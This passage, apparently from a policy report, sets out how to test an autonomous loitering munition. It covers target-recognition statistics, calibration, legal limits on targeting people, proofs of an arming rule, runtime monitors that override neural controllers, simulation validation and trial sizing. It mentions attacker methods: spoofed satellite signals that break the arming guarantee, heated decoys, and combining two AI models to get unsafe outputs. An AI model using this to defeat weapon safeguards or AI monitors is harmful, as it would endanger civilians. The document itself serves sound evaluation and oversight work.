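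Each entry should therefore carry the date someone last checked it, and the software should reject a list older than a set limit. Evaluators can compare 100 random entries with fresh imagery, but this won't reveal a school missing from the list. To find omissions, they have to start with 100 real schools and clinics in the region and count how many are on the list. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person cited in the Los Angeles Times. Testers could measure how many it misses by planting outdated entries and counting those it fails to flag.

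### Recognition and the mix of vehicles

Evaluators use several measures of how well software recognises a target. The *detection rate* is the share of real radar vehicles that the software declares to be targets. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of other vehicles that it declares to be targets. *Precision*, which the assurance case already uses, is the share of declared targets that are real radar vehicles. It depends on both rates and on how many vehicles of each kind are in the box.

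Suppose a munition searches a box containing 5 radar vehicles and 500 other vehicles. Its software has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it examines every vehicle, it declares an average of 4.75 radar vehicles (95% of 5) and 5 other vehicles (1% of 500) to be targets. Precision is therefore about 49% (4.75 of 9.75). If the munition dives on the first vehicle it declares a target, it is about as likely to hit something else as a radar.

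A box with 500 other vehicles is much busier than the munition's envelope allows. A quiet stretch of farmland might contain 50, counting parked tractors and passing lorries. The table shows how precision changes with the number of other vehicles and the false-alarm rate, assuming 5 radar vehicles and a 95% detection rate.

| Other vehicles in the box | False-alarm rate | Radars declared | Other vehicles declared | Precision |
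|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 4.75 | 5 | about 49% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 4.75 | 0.5 | about 90% |
| 50 | 1% | 4.75 | 0.5 | about 90% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.75 | 0.05 | about 99% |

Reducing the traffic to a tenth improves precision as much as reducing the false-alarm rate to a tenth. To meet the 95% threshold in the assurance case, the software could mistake at most one in 200 other vehicles for a radar in the quiet box, but only one in 2,000 in the busy box. The trial plan has to allow for the large number of vehicles needed to demonstrate such a low rate.

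An overall accuracy figure would hide all this. In the busy box with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software classifies 499.75 of the 505 vehicles correctly on average, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Software that never declared a target would classify 500 of the 505 correctly and score slightly higher.

The radars may also have driven away before the munition arrives, in which case every target it declares is false. With 50 other vehicles present and a false-alarm rate of 1% per vehicle, the munition has about a 40% chance of declaring at least one of them a target, assuming the errors are independent. Some trials should therefore take place over boxes with no radar.

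Evaluators also need to ask whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per picture or per vehicle. A rate of 1% per picture is much worse than 1% per vehicle if the munition takes many pictures of each lorry. With ten independent pictures, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one false alarm for a given lorry is nearly 10%. In practice the pictures are not fully independent, because a lorry that resembles a radar in one is likely to resemble it in others. The safest figure to ask for is the false-alarm rate per vehicle over a whole mission.

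### What published tests have found

Weapon makers' claims are often hard to check. The American company OKSI says its new seekers can find and recognise targets after launch without GPS or a radio link, but an article about them on the Polish technology site Chip.pl gives no error rates. Academic and government researchers publish more detail, though fielded weapons don't use their software.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. None of the detectors had seen the footage before. The researchers measured average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3% overall, and the best score on footage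 taken from the air was 27.1%. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, which is how a distant vehicle looks to a loitering munition.

These scores are probably much lower than a weapon maker would get, because the detectors were trained on civilian images. Some detectors also scored lower for leaving a tank's gun barrel out of the outline, which would hardly matter in an attack. But the task was easier than the munition's, because Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class. A detector could get a perfect score without telling a military vehicle from a civilian one.

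Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied software that distinguishes vehicle types in synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes. On a long-established set of ten vehicle types, the software chose the right type 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the software on what remained. It still chose correctly 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle.

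This shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya repeated the work with *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a much larger collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Software trained on two plain backgrounds scored 96.8% on other images from the same places but 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised its score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%. Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, but the collection's creators also reported low scores on this test, between 12.9% and 33.6% for comparable software.

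A test on new pictures from a familiar place is too easy, so the trials should use ground that the manufacturer has never photographed. Evaluators can also use Shaya's method of showing the software pictures of the range with the radar vehicle erased. If the software still declares a target, it is responding to the background.

Tests in clear weather can favour a model that does worse in snow. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested general-purpose image software on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Training only the last stage of one model on military pictures raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 84.0%. But when simulated snow covered 30% of each picture, the retrained version scored 43.1% and the original scored 49.1%. Retraining the whole model worked better. That version scored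 93.3% on clear images and was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow. The snow was simulated with small grey dots, and the researchers ran each test only once, so the exact figures won't transfer to real weather. The results still show why the assurance case applies its precision threshold to each type of weather separately.

### Unfamiliar objects and decoys

Most recognition software has to give each object one of the labels in its training data. If that data includes no combine harvesters, the software may label one a radar because that is the nearest match. Shaya ran an experiment that points to this danger. The software's training images showed all but a few vehicle types from a particular angle. It recognised those few types from that angle only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when the training images showed no type from that angle. It mostly gave them the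 labels of the types that were shown from that angle. A munition trained on thousands of pictures of radars and only a handful of farm machines could fail in the same way.

A test set should contain objects that are common in the area but absent from the training data, such as a crane lorry, a mobile phone mast on a trailer, or a fire engine with its ladder raised. It should also include radar models that are not on the munition's list. The manufacturer must not learn in advance which objects the testers will use, and the testers should keep some in reserve for later versions of the software. When the testers fly the munition in weather outside its envelope, they should record whether its software detects that the picture has become too poor.

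A munition should usually abstain when it encounters an unfamiliar object, meaning that it neither classifies nor attacks it. Evaluators should count how often it abstains both on unfamiliar objects and on real radars. Abstaining on 190 of 200 unfamiliar vehicles is of little use if the munition also abstains on half the radars, because it then cannot meet the claim that it finds and attacks at least 60% of them.

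Evaluators should report results for decoys separately, because decoys are designed to look like the target. Striking an inflatable radar in an empty field wastes a munition, but if the decoy is beside an occupied farmhouse, the strike could also kill the family inside. More training pictures won't help if the decoy and a real radar look identical on the munition's camera. A second kind of sensor might help, such as one that detects heat or radar transmissions. The enemy may then add a heater or a cheap transmitter to the decoy, so the opposing team in the trials should be free to do the same.

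### How sure the munition is

Recognition software usually gives each object a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores and counting how many the software identified correctly. If the munition identifies 200 objects as radars with about 90% confidence and 180 are radars, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 are, it is overconfident, and an attack rule that relies on the score is unsafe.

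Evaluators should report calibration together with the detection and false-alarm rates, because well-calibrated software can still be useless. In the box with 5 radars and 500 other vehicles, about 1% of the vehicles are radars. Software that gave every vehicle a 1% confidence of being a radar would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would never single out a radar. Neither Liezenga and colleagues nor van Woerden and colleagues measured calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether a weapon could rely on these models' confidence scores.

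Calibration can also fail when the mix of vehicles changes, even if the software and the weather stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer calibrates the munition on a range where half the vehicles are radars. A score of 90% there means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a radar. In the busy box, other vehicles outnumber radars by 100 to 1, so the same picture gives odds of 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. A munition set to attack at 90% confidence would dive on vehicles that are very probably not radars.

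Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix, but nobody knows exactly how many vehicles an enemy has in a given area. Evaluators should find out what mix is built into the software and who can change it, then test the munition with several mixes. They should also look at the highest scores separately. A false alarm at 60% confidence does no harm if the munition attacks only above 95%, but if a group of lorries regularly scores 99%, the munition could be unusable. Any later training can change the scores, so the calibration results apply only to the version the testers flew.

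### People, and objects that are military by nature

The hardest objection to relying on a weapon's onboard knowledge is that its sensors record shape, heat and movement, while the legal protection of people depends on what they are doing, what they intend and what has happened to them. The law of war protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them unable to fight.

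A soldier lying still in a ditch may be asleep, hiding or badly wounded. If the three look the same from above, the software has to give the same answer for all of them, and training on more pictures won't remove the error. Software could probably recognise a man standing in the open with his hands raised, holding a white cloth. But an image may not show that a unit has surrendered by radio, or whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals.

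A detector can become extremely good at finding people without gaining any ability to judge which of them it would be lawful to attack. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, no detector scored above 60% on the stricter measure for anything except people who appeared large in the picture. The footage contained 5,414 labelled people, and every label was simply "person".

Humans looking at a video feed also get this wrong. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. A defender of autonomous weapons could fairly ask for a test in which trained operators and the software judge the same recordings of actors fighting, surrendering or pretending to be wounded. If the software did as well as the operators, the objection would be weaker for cases like those in the recordings. It would still partly hold, because operators can question troops nearby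 or ask who lives in a house before they decide, while the munition with a jammed link has only its sensor and its stored data.

The most practical reply is to keep autonomous weapons away from decisions about people. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) calls for a legally binding treaty that would forbid autonomous weapons to target human beings and, quoting the International Committee of the Red Cross, limit them to "objects that are military objectives by nature". Tanks and air-defence radars fit that description, but a school that soldiers use as a barracks does not, because it is a military objective only through its use, which can change within hours. In an article for CEPA, Federico Borsari expects autonomous targeting to stay largely within tasks where military and civilian objects are easier to tell apart, such as attacking air defences. He argues that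 such limited use weakens some of the arguments for an outright ban.

This restriction is valuable, and testers can check much of it. They can inspect the munition's target library, then put people and civilian vehicles in front of its sensor and count how often it declares one a target. But appearance doesn't always show whether something is military by nature. The ten "military vehicles" in Shaya's older image set include a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer, which civilians also use.

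The restriction also does not remove people from the attack. A radar vehicle usually has a crew, and they have no way to signal to the munition that they have decided to surrender. The commander must still judge proportionality if the vehicle is next to a clinic.

Armed forces may also abandon the restriction under the pressure of war. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions. Makers advertise most of them as needing a human to authorise each strike. Bode and Watts concluded that armed forces appear to have used such weapons against people and a widening range of objects, sometimes in cities. The hypothetical munition's target library might contain only three radar models when it is tested, but its owner could later add lorries or people with a software update.

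## Verifying how the weapon behaves

A munition that detects it has crossed the edge of the box must also disarm itself. A manufacturer might call that behaviour "proven" based on four very different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A model of the software obeys a stated rule for every input the model allows | The model matches the real software, hardware and surroundings |
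| Enforced runtime limit | A simple mechanism blocks an action whenever its own inputs show that the weapon has reached a limit | Those inputs are right, the mechanism works, and blocking the action is safe |
| Simulation | How often the software fails in the simulated scenarios | The simulated sensors, enemies and civilians resemble real ones |
| Observed trials | What particular munitions did on particular days | Later munitions and conditions resemble those in the trials |

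The table starts with the evidence that covers the most cases. A proof can cover every possible input to a model of the munition. A test flight uses the real munition but covers only one set of conditions, so neither can replace the other.

### A proof about the arming rule

The munition must never be armed outside the box or after 30 minutes. Engineers can put this rule in a small program, separate from the recognition software, that controls the switch between the detonator and the warhead. Ten times a second, the program checks whether the recognition software has requested an attack, the estimated position is far enough inside the box, and the clock is still within the limit. It arms the warhead only if all three conditions are met. The three checks have eight combinations of results, so an engineer can confirm by hand that only one of them arms the warhead. For larger programs, a model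 checker can do the same for millions of combinations.

The proof also has to define "far enough inside". Let *e* be the largest possible error in the position estimate and *d* the greatest distance the munition can fly between two checks. The program requires a margin of *e* + *d* from every edge. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The munition starts the flight disarmed.
2. If the program arms it, the estimated position is at least *e* + *d* inside the box, so the true position is at least *d* inside.
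3. The munition can fly no further than *d* before the next check, so it is still inside the box when that check takes place.
4. The next check either finds the full margin again or disarms the warhead. The munition is therefore never armed outside the box.

If the munition dives at 60 metres per second, *d* is 6 m. With a possible drift of 360 m, the required margin is 366 m, so the 400 m margin suggested earlier is enough. The same reasoning works for the clock, with a margin of a tenth of a second.

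The second step holds only if the position error is no larger than *e*. If a false satellite signal shifts the estimate by 600 m, the munition may be armed 200 m outside the box while its estimate puts it 400 m inside. The logic of the proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. The proof also assumes that the finished code matches the model, that the switch works, and that no other circuit can set off the warhead. It is useful because it reduces a question about behaviour to one about navigation error, which testers can measure on a range.

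The rule also doesn't restrict what the munition attacks, so a munition that complies with it could still hit a bus in the middle of the box at minute 12.

### What proofs about neural networks cover

Engineers can prove that the program follows the arming rule because they can write down exactly what it should do. They can't do this for "recognises a radar vehicle", because they would need to define, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a radar vehicle. They train a neural network because they don't have such a definition.

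Researchers instead try to prove the narrower claim that a network gives the same answer for one picture however its pixels change within a stated limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for tools that attempt such proofs. Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample, or fail to reach an answer in time. In one group of problems, the brightness of each pixel could change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

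In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each of the 10,000 pixels could stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, so a proof of that guarantee would cover 3^10,000 pictures, far more than any test programme could try. But all those pictures would look the same to a person, and none would show the vehicle from behind or in fog.

The networks in that group also classified only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The organisers had cut them down to two or three layers to make proofs feasible. Another group of problems used a much larger network, with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems let only a single pixel change. Ladner and colleagues conclude that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

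Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aviation, describes an early tool that proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The computation it needed grew exponentially with network size. Those networks also took inputs such as distance and heading, so the properties could describe a physical situation, which is much harder when the input is an image. Object detection software is harder still to verify because it outputs the locations of objects as well as their labels. According to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on object detection, formal proofs for such software are "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

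*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends verification from pixel changes to camera movements. The researchers calculated how each pixel can change when a camera moves in front of a flat surface, then tried to prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout the movement. For a network that reports whether a runway is visible, they succeeded on 16% of test images when the camera could shift by 10 cm, and on 1% when it could rotate by 1°.

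The method couldn't rule out failure on the other images, but the network wouldn't necessarily fail on them. The network's developers also hadn't trained it to resist such changes. Still, the invented munition flies 10 cm in about three thousandths of a second. The method also works only for scenes that are mostly flat, unlike a vehicle with a raised antenna.

A finished proof may not hold on the computer that runs the network, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules partly because rounding can change a result that lies very close to a boundary. An evaluator should ask whether a manufacturer's proof accounts for rounding on the munition's processor.

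### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Engineers who can't prove that complex software is correct can still limit what it can do. The standard arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether the machine is nearing a limit. If it gets too close, the decision logic switches control to a simpler backup controller. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network. The munition's arming program is a very basic version, in which the backup action is to disarm.

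The best-documented military case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. AI software first flew it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", first proven in the 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force later flew the AI in dogfights against a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, the safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

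A newer system limits the aircraft more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. The software, called Guardrails, repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn. It then mixed the pilot's command with the command for that turn:

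command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* measures how much room the predicted turn would leave before a limit, and β sets how early the software intervenes. Far from any limit, *h* is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has almost full control. When no room is left, *h* is 0 and λ is 1, so the software has full control.

The aircraft stayed within its position and altitude limits in every test, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The mathematical model had guaranteed no overshoot because it represented the aircraft's response to commands as a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

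The flights are good evidence that such limits can work on a real jet, but Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of technology, and a human rather than an AI flew the aircraft. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), paired a related limit with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### What a munition should do instead of attacking

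When a limit stops the X-62A's experimental software, a pilot can fly the aircraft home. The hypothetical munition has no pilot and was not designed to land, so its engineers need a different fallback.

The right fallback depends on the stage of the flight. While the munition is searching, it can stay disarmed and fly to a disposal area that the crew chose before launch and checked for people. If it has lost its position, it can't find that area, and coming down at once over open farmland is probably better than flying on, because the longer it flies, the farther it could be from the box.

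Suppose the munition can pull out of a dive only above 150 m. Below that height it can only disarm, and it will still hit whatever is underneath. Guardrails keeps an aircraft in situations where the backup turn is still possible. No attack can meet that condition to the end, because the munition is supposed to hit something. The last full check of the munition's position, time and target therefore has to happen above 150 m.

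Aborting can also do harm. A 15 kg munition at 60 metres per second carries about as much energy as a small car at 24 km/h, so it can kill someone without exploding. If the warhead survives the crash, it may explode and kill someone months later. Detonating it in the air avoids that danger but scatters fragments. A munition that pulls away from a radar in a field could crash into a nearby farmhouse. The radar may then help to shoot down an aircraft whose crew expected it to have been destroyed. In missile defence, an interceptor that aborts may leave a ship unprotected. An enemy who learns what triggers an abort can also try to cause one, for example by sending false satellite signals that make the munition appear to be outside its permitted area.

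The munition should still abort an attack when in doubt, because an inert crash in a field is usually far better than an explosion on the wrong vehicle. But the assurance case so far counts any timely disarming as a success. It needs a further claim about where the munition comes down and whether its warhead is safe to approach. Testers can trigger aborts at several heights, with and without a position fix, and record the landing point and the warhead's condition.

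### Checking the simulation against real flights

A simulator can run 100,000 missions, including some that would be too dangerous to fly, in the time it takes to prepare a few real ones. This gives evaluators a failure rate for simulated missions. To find out whether that rate applies to real missions, they have to validate the simulator. They should use it to predict the results of real flights, and record the predictions before the flights take place.

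Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will mistake 12 of 400 lorries for radars, but it mistakes 30 in flight. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so evaluators shouldn't use the simulator's recognition results until its builders find the cause. The simulator may still model wind and fuel accurately, so evaluators should validate its flight physics, sensor pictures and jamming separately. They should also check each type of weather separately, as the assurance case does for precision.

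Simulated scenery needs particular care because recognition software can learn the background instead of the vehicle, as Shaya's experiments with blanked-out vehicles showed. Software trained and tested in the same simulator could learn the peculiarities of the simulator's fields and trees. Enemy and civilian behaviour is even harder to validate, because a test range has no enemies or civilians. Engineers can only guess how an enemy crew will respond to a new weapon, whereas they can measure how a wing responds to wind.

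Even mature simulators don't fully match real flight. After the first AI flights on the X-62A, DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. The announcement doesn't give the size of those differences. They could matter a great deal for a munition, since a slightly slower response to the controls could raise the minimum height at which it can still pull out of a dive.

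### From tested behaviour to behaviour in the field

Real flights have a similar weakness, because someone still has to argue that later missions will resemble them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine that argument in detail in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, but for AI agents that help commanders plan operations, allocate units and keep track of the battlefield. These agents choose their own steps, consult sources, remember earlier sessions and delegate work to other agents. The paper explicitly excludes narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning, which probably make up most of the software in a munition like the invented one.

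Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them. The first two columns of the table summarise their analysis. The third applies it to the invented munition, which they did not do.

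| Assumption | Why AI agents weaken it | Does it hold for the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise new actions as they work | Mostly, since it can only search, track, dive or abort |
| Testers can specify its inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult | For its list of sensors, but not for what an enemy puts in front of them |
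| Its connections to other systems are fixed | Agents can gain new tools and helpers after testing | Yes, unless it accepts target data from other systems |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow | Partly, since an early turn changes what it sees later |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a new software version | Partly, since its software may stay the same while enemy decoys improve |
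| Its objective stays fixed | Agents can reorder their priorities | Yes, if the crew sets the target types before launch |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages that testers can't specify in advance | Better for one munition than for a group |
| A human can understand the system and stop it in time | Agents can be opaque, fast and numerous | No, once the enemy jams the link |

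One of their invented scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" might check only the first and conclude that the agent handles reassignments well.

Richard and colleagues' central finding is that the weak point is the argument linking the evidence to the claims. Even when the claims are clear and the test results are honest, the results may not support a conclusion about the system in the field. They therefore propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case could try to support.

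Three of the claims concern what the agent may do: its users trust it only for a bounded mission, evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen. Three more concern change over time: testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified, and get corrections to every relevant part of the agent's memory in time. The last four concern groups of agents: evaluators re-establish confidence in the parts once they work together, observe the messages between them, trace failures and the spread of errors, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. None of the ten covers human supervision, which the paper leaves to studies of operators.

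Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. If the methods mature, they could support some narrower claims, including claims about bounded missions, explicit runtime rules and measured variation between runs. The evidence for these conclusions is limited because the researchers used public documents, inferred the weaknesses instead of testing an agent, and relied on many proposed methods that nobody has tried in command and control.

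Several of the conclusions still apply to munitions. The bounded mission corresponds to the operating envelope, and the arming program is an explicit runtime rule. Testers also need to judge the whole course of action. If a munition follows a bus for two minutes with 99% confidence, loses it behind a barn and then hits a radar, a tester who records only hits will count that as a success. For munitions too, test results are only weakly linked to performance in the field.

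The concerns about changing memory and shifting priorities hardly apply to a munition with frozen software that flies once, but they would apply if its manufacturer added an AI agent that planned the search or learned from earlier flights.

### Groups of weapons

Forces may send several munitions into the same area, and tests of single munitions can't show how a group will behave. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to get unsafe outputs from two AI models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them.

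Munitions that share information could fail in a comparable way. Suppose the invented munition attacks only at 95% confidence and is 70% confident that a particular lorry is a target, so in every solo test it correctly leaves the lorry alone. Then four munitions see the lorry and pool their results, starting from even odds. Confidence of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. If the software treats the four sightings as independent, it multiplies the odds and gets about 30 to 1, or 97% confidence, and the group attacks. But the sightings aren't independent, because all four run the same software and make the same mistake about the same lorry.

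Shared software also makes it more likely that many munitions will make the same mistake at once. If each of ten munitions had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a lorry for a radar, the chance that all ten would do so would be about one in ten trillion. With identical software and similar views, it could be close to 5%. The nuclear industry has a related problem with digital control systems. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, the main concern there about simultaneous failures is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. For munitions, that would mean paying for two recognition systems, which might still share errors if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

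A group of munitions can also cause harm that the commander did not consider, even when each munition stays within its own limits. For example, a commander may accept the risk from one explosion at a radar near a farmhouse, but three munitions then attack the radar within ten seconds. Testers should therefore count attacks per target as well as mistakes per munition.

Testing every combination of states quickly becomes impossible as a group of munitions grows. If each munition can be in any of five states, such as searching or diving, four munitions have 625 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Runtime limits can help because they don't require testers to foresee each combination. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of runtime checks on groups of F-16s under neural-network control.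 The checks provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But avoiding collisions is easier to define than attacking the right vehicles in the right numbers. Limiting the group's total attacks also requires communication, which the enemy may jam.

A simpler solution is to keep the munitions apart by dividing the box into four squares of 5 km by 5 km and giving each munition one square. Two munitions can then attack the same vehicle only if it crosses between squares. The munitions don't need to communicate, and the results from solo tests apply much more directly. However, the search area is smaller, because a 400 m margin from every edge removes about 29% of each small square, compared with 15% of the whole box. A munition that finds nothing also can't be used in another square. Separation doesn't prevent a shared software fault, which could lead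 all four munitions to attack the same wrong kind of vehicle.

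## Planning the trials: how many, how realistic, run by whom

Suppose the invented munition makes 50 attacks in trials and hits a listed radar vehicle every time. A munition that picked the wrong target in 5% of its attacks would still do the same about one time in 13, so the result doesn't establish even the 95% precision that the assurance case requires. Before the first flight, evaluators have to work out how many attacks they need, which depends on how rare an error they want to rule out.

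### How many attacks a claim needs

The *wrong-target rate* is the share of a munition's attacks that are on something other than a listed target. An evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1% after 299 independent attacks without an error. If the rate were exactly 1%, the probability of n attacks in a row without an error would be 0.99^n. That is 37% for 100 attacks and 13% for 200, and it first falls below 5% at 299. For a munition with a higher rate, the probability would be lower still.

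For other error rates, a useful shortcut is that the 95% upper bound is about 3/n after n attacks with no errors. The exact bound is the rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. The table gives exact figures, except where marked, and assumes each attack costs $50,000, an invented figure.

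| Claimed wrong-target rate | Attacks needed with no error | Attacks needed with one error | Cost with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | $3 million |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | $15 million |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | $150 million |

A test this strict also fails many good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would complete 299 attacks without an error only 22% of the time. Allowing one error in 473 attacks raises its chance of passing to about 32%. A manufacturer who wants to be confident of passing needs a munition far better than the threshold, or a much longer trial.

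The evaluator has to fix the number of attacks and the permitted errors in advance. Suppose a programme office plans 299 attacks with no errors allowed, sees one error, and then extends the trial to 473 attacks with one error allowed. Either rule alone would give a munition with a 1% wrong-target rate about a 5% chance of passing. Switching rules after the first error raises that chance to nearly 8%, because the munition can pass under either one.

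Trials cannot show that the munition never hits anything outside its box, no matter how many are run without a failure. That claim has to rest mainly on the proof about the arming rule and on measurements of navigation error.

### Why 299 attacks may be worth fewer

The calculation assumes that each attack is an independent test under the conditions the weapon will meet. Real trials rarely achieve this. Attacks in clear weather provide almost no evidence about performance in haze, and 30 attacks on the same farm track share the same hedges, light and parked tractors.

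Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If a trial has n attacks in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the trial gives as much information as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent attacks. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, 300 attacks at ten sites, 30 at each, are equivalent to about 31 independent attacks, which raises the upper bound on the wrong-target rate from 1% to about 10%. A trial without errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so using many sites is safer than guessing it.

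Flying many copies of the munition helps to find manufacturing faults, such as a loose connector, but not software faults that all copies share. If the program mistakes one model of crane lorry for a radar, 299 copies could all pass on a range without such a lorry and all fail on a road where one is parked. An enemy also won't choose conditions at random. Once an enemy discovers that a certain net or decoy works, they will use it much more often than it appeared in the trials.

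After a software change, testers may have to start the count again, because the 299 attacks were evidence about the old version. The US Department of Defense directive is more flexible. It calls for tailored tests of each new or revised operating state, such as searching or diving, and allows for a new test of the whole system if the change affects how the weapon moves between states. Testers can sometimes keep old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through both versions. If only the fuel gauge software changed and both versions report exactly the same targets, the old recognition results probably still apply. They are much weaker evidence about a retrained recognition network, because any of its outputs may have changed.

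### Spreading the trials over the operating envelope

Suppose the trial plan varies six conditions that are either present or absent: darkness, haze, strong wind, loss of satellite navigation, camouflage nets, and decoys. With three radar models, that makes 192 combinations. Fifty-nine clean attacks in each would total 11,328 and cost about $566 million.

Testers can reduce this with *design of experiments*, choosing combinations of conditions so that each attack tests several at once. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as darkness with decoys or haze with a particular radar model. Sixty attacks for each combination would total 480 and cost $24 million. Half of the attacks would take place in darkness, half in haze, and so on, and every pair of conditions would occur in at least 60. If all the attacks were correct and reasonably independent,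 that would support the 95% precision threshold for each pair.

With only eight combinations, the trials may never reveal a failure that occurs only when haze, nets and decoys coincide, because the plan guarantees every pair of conditions but not every group of three. Some pairs also occur in only one combination, so a failure there could be due to something else in that combination. Testers should keep part of the budget for following up such results and for the combinations that commanders expect to meet most often. They also can't schedule the weather, so a plan with a fixed end date tends to finish with too many attacks in good weather.

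DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, supports using design of experiments to get more from scarce resources. It also reports that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than to reproduce operational conditions. Such a test can succeed under conditions the agency chose because they made success likely.

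Some restrictions on trials may be stricter than necessary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failed uncrewed flight doesn't endanger a pilot. That could make more flights affordable, although people on the ground would still need the same protection.

### Captive flights, live shots and simulation

Most of the munition's possible mistakes happen before it dives, so testers don't need to destroy a munition to find them. In a *captive flight*, an aircraft carries the munition's sensor and computer over the test area and brings them back. The software searches for targets and declares them as usual, but nothing leaves the aircraft.

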